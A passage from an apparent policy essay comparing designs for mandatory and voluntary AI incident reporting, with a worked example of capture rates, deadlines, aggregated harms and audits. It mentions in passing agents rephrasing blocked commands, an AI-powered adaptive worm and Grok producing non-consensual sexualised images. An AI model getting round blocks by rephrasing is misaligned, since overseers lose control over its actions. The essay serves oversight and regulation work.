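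Any fixed list misses new kinds of failure, and companies can exploit its exceptions. Wei and Heim cite a study of American states that exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. The exception for test targets would need similar care, since a company might call almost any system a test target after an incident.

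Developers would bear most of the burden, because they would have to search their logs for listed events. The regulator would need staff who could understand the reports, but it would rarely have to argue about what might have happened.

### Judging what could have happened

> A developer shall report any event that revealed a fault in its AI system or safeguards, if a recurrence of that fault in ordinary use would be likely to cause death or other serious harm.

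This adapts the American rule for medical device malfunctions and can cover failures that nobody has thought to list. In one of Gomez and colleagues' cases, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which other software accepts as proof of identity. The actual harm scored 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, but could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had exploited the weakness. No model malfunctioned, so the list would not cover this event. The potential-severity test might cover it if the reporting duty applied to platforms as well as developers.

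The easiest way for a company to evade the rule is to describe a fault narrowly. "The model submits incomplete visa forms" sounds harmless even if it happens every week. The same fault could also be described as "the model cannot tell a practice website from a live one", which could be dangerous in a hospital or a power station. Both descriptions are accurate, so guidance would have to specify how general a company's description should be.

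An honest company could also miss an event because its staff didn't see the danger, while another might report far too much to avoid fines. Reviewers would have to consider the potential severity of everything the company recorded, so this option is the most work for developers and probably the hardest for a regulator to enforce.

### A narrow duty with a protected channel

The mandatory part would use the wording for serious harm, followed by a voluntary part:

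> Anyone may report any other event to an independent body, which must remove identifying details before sharing the report. No regulator may use the report as evidence against the person or company that filed it. This protection does not cover crimes, events that caused serious harm, or evidence a regulator obtains elsewhere.

The number of reports is almost impossible to predict. NASA runs voluntary reporting systems for American aviation and railways. According to Wei and Heim, the aviation system has received more than two million reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined the railway system, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would resemble aviation, because developers compete fiercely and guard technical information, and the industry has almost no trade unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

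This option would miss any events that companies preferred to keep quiet, and those could be the most informative ones. A company could ignore the voluntary channel. It could also send in damaging evidence to make that evidence unusable in court, which is why the last sentence of the wording protects the report but not facts that a regulator discovers independently. Taxpayers would probably pay for the independent body. Employees who reported would still risk their employer guessing who they were.

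### One invented year at a developer

Suppose, for illustration, that a large developer has 2,000 incidents in a year. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. At roughly those proportions, 10 of the developer's incidents would cause major harm, 360 minor harm and 1,630 none. AI incidents may well have a different mix.

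Suppose that 200 of the 1,990 incidents without serious harm could have caused it. A regulator interested in serious danger would want to hear about 210 events, which are these 200 and the 10 that did cause serious harm. The list of precursors covers 40 of the 200 and omits the other 160.

The example makes four more assumptions. The developer records the same share of every kind of event. Where the rule requires it, the developer reports every recorded event that caused serious harm or appears on the list. Under the potential-severity rule, it correctly identifies half of the recorded events that could have caused serious harm. Under the last option, the developer or its staff voluntarily report a quarter of the recorded events that could have caused serious harm.

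The table shows how many of the 210 events the regulator or the independent body would learn about. A capture rate of 90% is close to the 91% that Wei and Heim cite for collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and 10% is a little below the 14% that HHS OIG first found in American hospitals.

| Option | Dangerous events covered | Reports at 90% capture | At 50% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm only | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
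| Serious harm and listed precursors | 50 | 45 | 25 | 5 |
| Potential severity | 210 | 99 | 55 | 11 |
| Narrow duty and protected channel | 10 mandatory, 200 voluntary | 54 | 30 | 6 |

At 50% capture, the developer records 5 events with serious harm, 20 listed precursors and 80 other events that could have been serious. Under the potential-severity rule, it files the first 5 and half of the other 100, for the highest total, 55. But those 55 include only about 10 of the listed precursors, whereas under the list it files all 20. The potential-severity rule therefore finds more kinds of danger but is less reliable for the kinds on the list.

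The ranking depends on how often we assume the developer recognises potentially serious events and how often we assume people volunteer reports. If the developer identified fewer than one in five of its potentially serious events, the potential-severity rule would produce fewer reports than the list, whatever the capture rate. The protected channel would match the list only if people volunteered reports of at least one in five events. Nobody has measured either rate for AI.

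A fall in capture can affect the number of reports more than the choice of rule does. At 10% capture, the broadest duty produces 11 reports, barely more than the narrowest produces at 90%. Starting from the list at 10% capture, a regulator would gain 6 reports by switching to potential severity and 20 by getting the developer to record half of its incidents.

When few events are recorded, a lack of reports is also hard to interpret. If each event independently has a 10% chance of being recorded, a rule limited to serious harm has a 35% chance of producing no reports in a year with 10 serious injuries or comparable losses. With the list, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

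Software can search for some listed events, such as connections to unauthorised addresses. Suppose this raises the share of listed precursors that are captured to 50%, while the share for everything else stays at 10%. The list would then produce 21 reports and the potential-severity rule 19, so the list's advantage comes from naming events that a company can search for.

The broader rule also takes more work. At 50% capture, the developer has 1,000 recorded incidents to assess. If each assessment takes half an hour and each report takes 20 hours, the potential-severity rule takes 1,600 hours, compared with 500 hours to write the reports the list requires. If the developer also reported, out of caution, one in 20 of the 895 less dangerous incidents, the regulator would have about 45 more reports to read.

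### The case for a narrower duty

Supporters of a narrow duty can point to mandatory reporting of data breaches, which seems to have reduced harm. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies improved their security. There is no comparable result for near-miss reporting in hospitals. But companies must report a breach even if nobody has yet misused the data, so this evidence supports a short list of serious events at least as well as a rule that requires reports only after someone is injured.

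Cost is another good argument. California's advisers cited an estimate that ten years of mandatory cyber incident reporting in the United States would cost billions of dollars, although they expected the benefits to be larger. Denmark's experience suggests that a scheme with too many reports can lose political support.

A broad duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more listed events than one that barely monitors them, so it will file more reports and may look less safe. A rule limited to serious harm discourages monitoring less, because deaths and large losses often become known even if the company wasn't monitoring for them.

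These arguments seem strong enough to keep small companies and ordinary software under the narrow duty. They are weaker for the few developers with the most capable models. Those companies already run monitoring systems, and in the example the list would require only 20 additional reports a year from them at 50% capture. The list would still discourage monitoring, which is the main reason to combine it with independent audits.

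### Deadlines and later reports

California's reporting deadline runs from the developer's discovery of an incident, so a company that is slow to notice gets more time to report. A rule could instead start the reporting period when the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect a reportable event, and count a credible outside warning as such grounds. The rule would also have to deal with automated alerts that nobody reads, perhaps by treating the company as aware of an alert seven days after it is issued.

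Abraham and colleagues suggest deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. A company can't explain a complex failure in 24 hours, so Wei and Heim suggest an early report that the company can amend after investigating. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template works this way. Companies first report what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definite cause in the final report. CSET and the OECD want much more detail from the start. The Commission's approach seems better for urgent events, if the law sets a date for the final report and doesn't treat a first guess as an admission.

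Forms also need clearly defined dates. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" on the Commission's form could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For a wrongly refused loan, those dates could be months apart.

Companies could report frequent minor events, such as agents rephrasing blocked commands, in a monthly return that counts each type. The return should cover only events that the company understands the cause of and that caused no serious harm. The company would file a separate report if a count rose sharply or an event differed from the rest. The regulator should publish these counts alongside the individual reports, unlike the FDA, which for years kept summary reports of surgical stapler malfunctions out of its public database.

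### Small harms that add up

Reporting thresholds for single events miss harm that is minor in each case but widespread. Gomez and colleagues discuss Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while millions together score 4 or 5.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause, then compare the total with measurable limits. These include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, disruption lasting over 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. An AI rule could similarly add up events caused by the same fault over a set period, such as 90 days.

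Some harms can't be counted as separate events. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many would have had these problems without a chatbot. A rule that required a report whenever such users exist would require one every week, so Gomez and colleagues propose reporting abnormal changes instead. For example, if the rule required a report when the number of such users stayed at least 25% above its usual level for four weeks, a rise from 500,000 to 625,000 that lasted four weeks would trigger one, assuming that total use had not changed.

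Companies could get around such a rule by choosing a high baseline or changing how they classify conversations. Regulators would need standard categories first, and companies would have to reclassify old conversations whenever they changed their method.

### Who reports, and with what protection

A reporting duty that applied only to developers would miss some incidents, because once people run a model on their own machines, its developer may never learn what it did. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They therefore call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents.

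People also tend to report problems to whoever sold them the product. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A firm that builds an application on someone else's model should therefore have to pass reports of serious incidents to the developer and the regulator, because the firm and the developer may otherwise each have only part of the evidence.

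Abraham and colleagues suggest liability protection or "good faith" credit for companies that disclose near misses. Credit seems safer than immunity. A regulator could reduce the penalty for an underlying violation if the company reported the event promptly, and increase it if the company concealed the event. Employees need separate protection from retaliation and a way to report without going through their managers, because leniency toward the company doesn't protect an engineer who fears losing a job.

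### Auditing capture and revising the list

Auditors could estimate a developer's capture rate much as researchers do for hospitals. Suppose they search a sample of the developer's logs and find 40 reportable events, of which the developer had recorded 20. The estimated capture rate is 50%. If the developer had recorded 50 events across the full set of logs, the estimated total would be 50 divided by 0.5, or 100.

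This calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, but auditors and companies will both find obvious events more easily, so the estimated capture rate is probably too high. Random samples may also be inefficient. If one session in 10,000 contains a reportable event, auditors would have to read 400,000 sessions to find about 40. They could instead use automated searches for suspicious signs, as hospital reviewers use trigger tools, and add a smaller random sample to look for events those searches miss.

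The auditors should check reporting decisions as well as records, since a company can record an event but wrongly decide it isn't reportable. Investigating why the most serious events happened is a separate job, for which Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency similar to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the EU's rules for not requiring an independent external investigation.

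Legislators could let the regulator revise the list once a year after public consultation, and add an urgent item immediately for up to six months. The regulator would look for possible additions in voluntary reports, audits and incidents abroad. If an item had produced many reports but no useful action for two years, the regulator would have to narrow it, move it to the batch return or explain why it should stay.

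Outsiders can judge those decisions only if they know what happened to earlier reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries' reporting systems partly by whether they publish official records of specific incidents and explicitly cover near misses. The annual review could publish the number of reports for each item, the estimated capture rate and the changes that followed, leaving out enough detail to protect reporters and avoid helping attackers.
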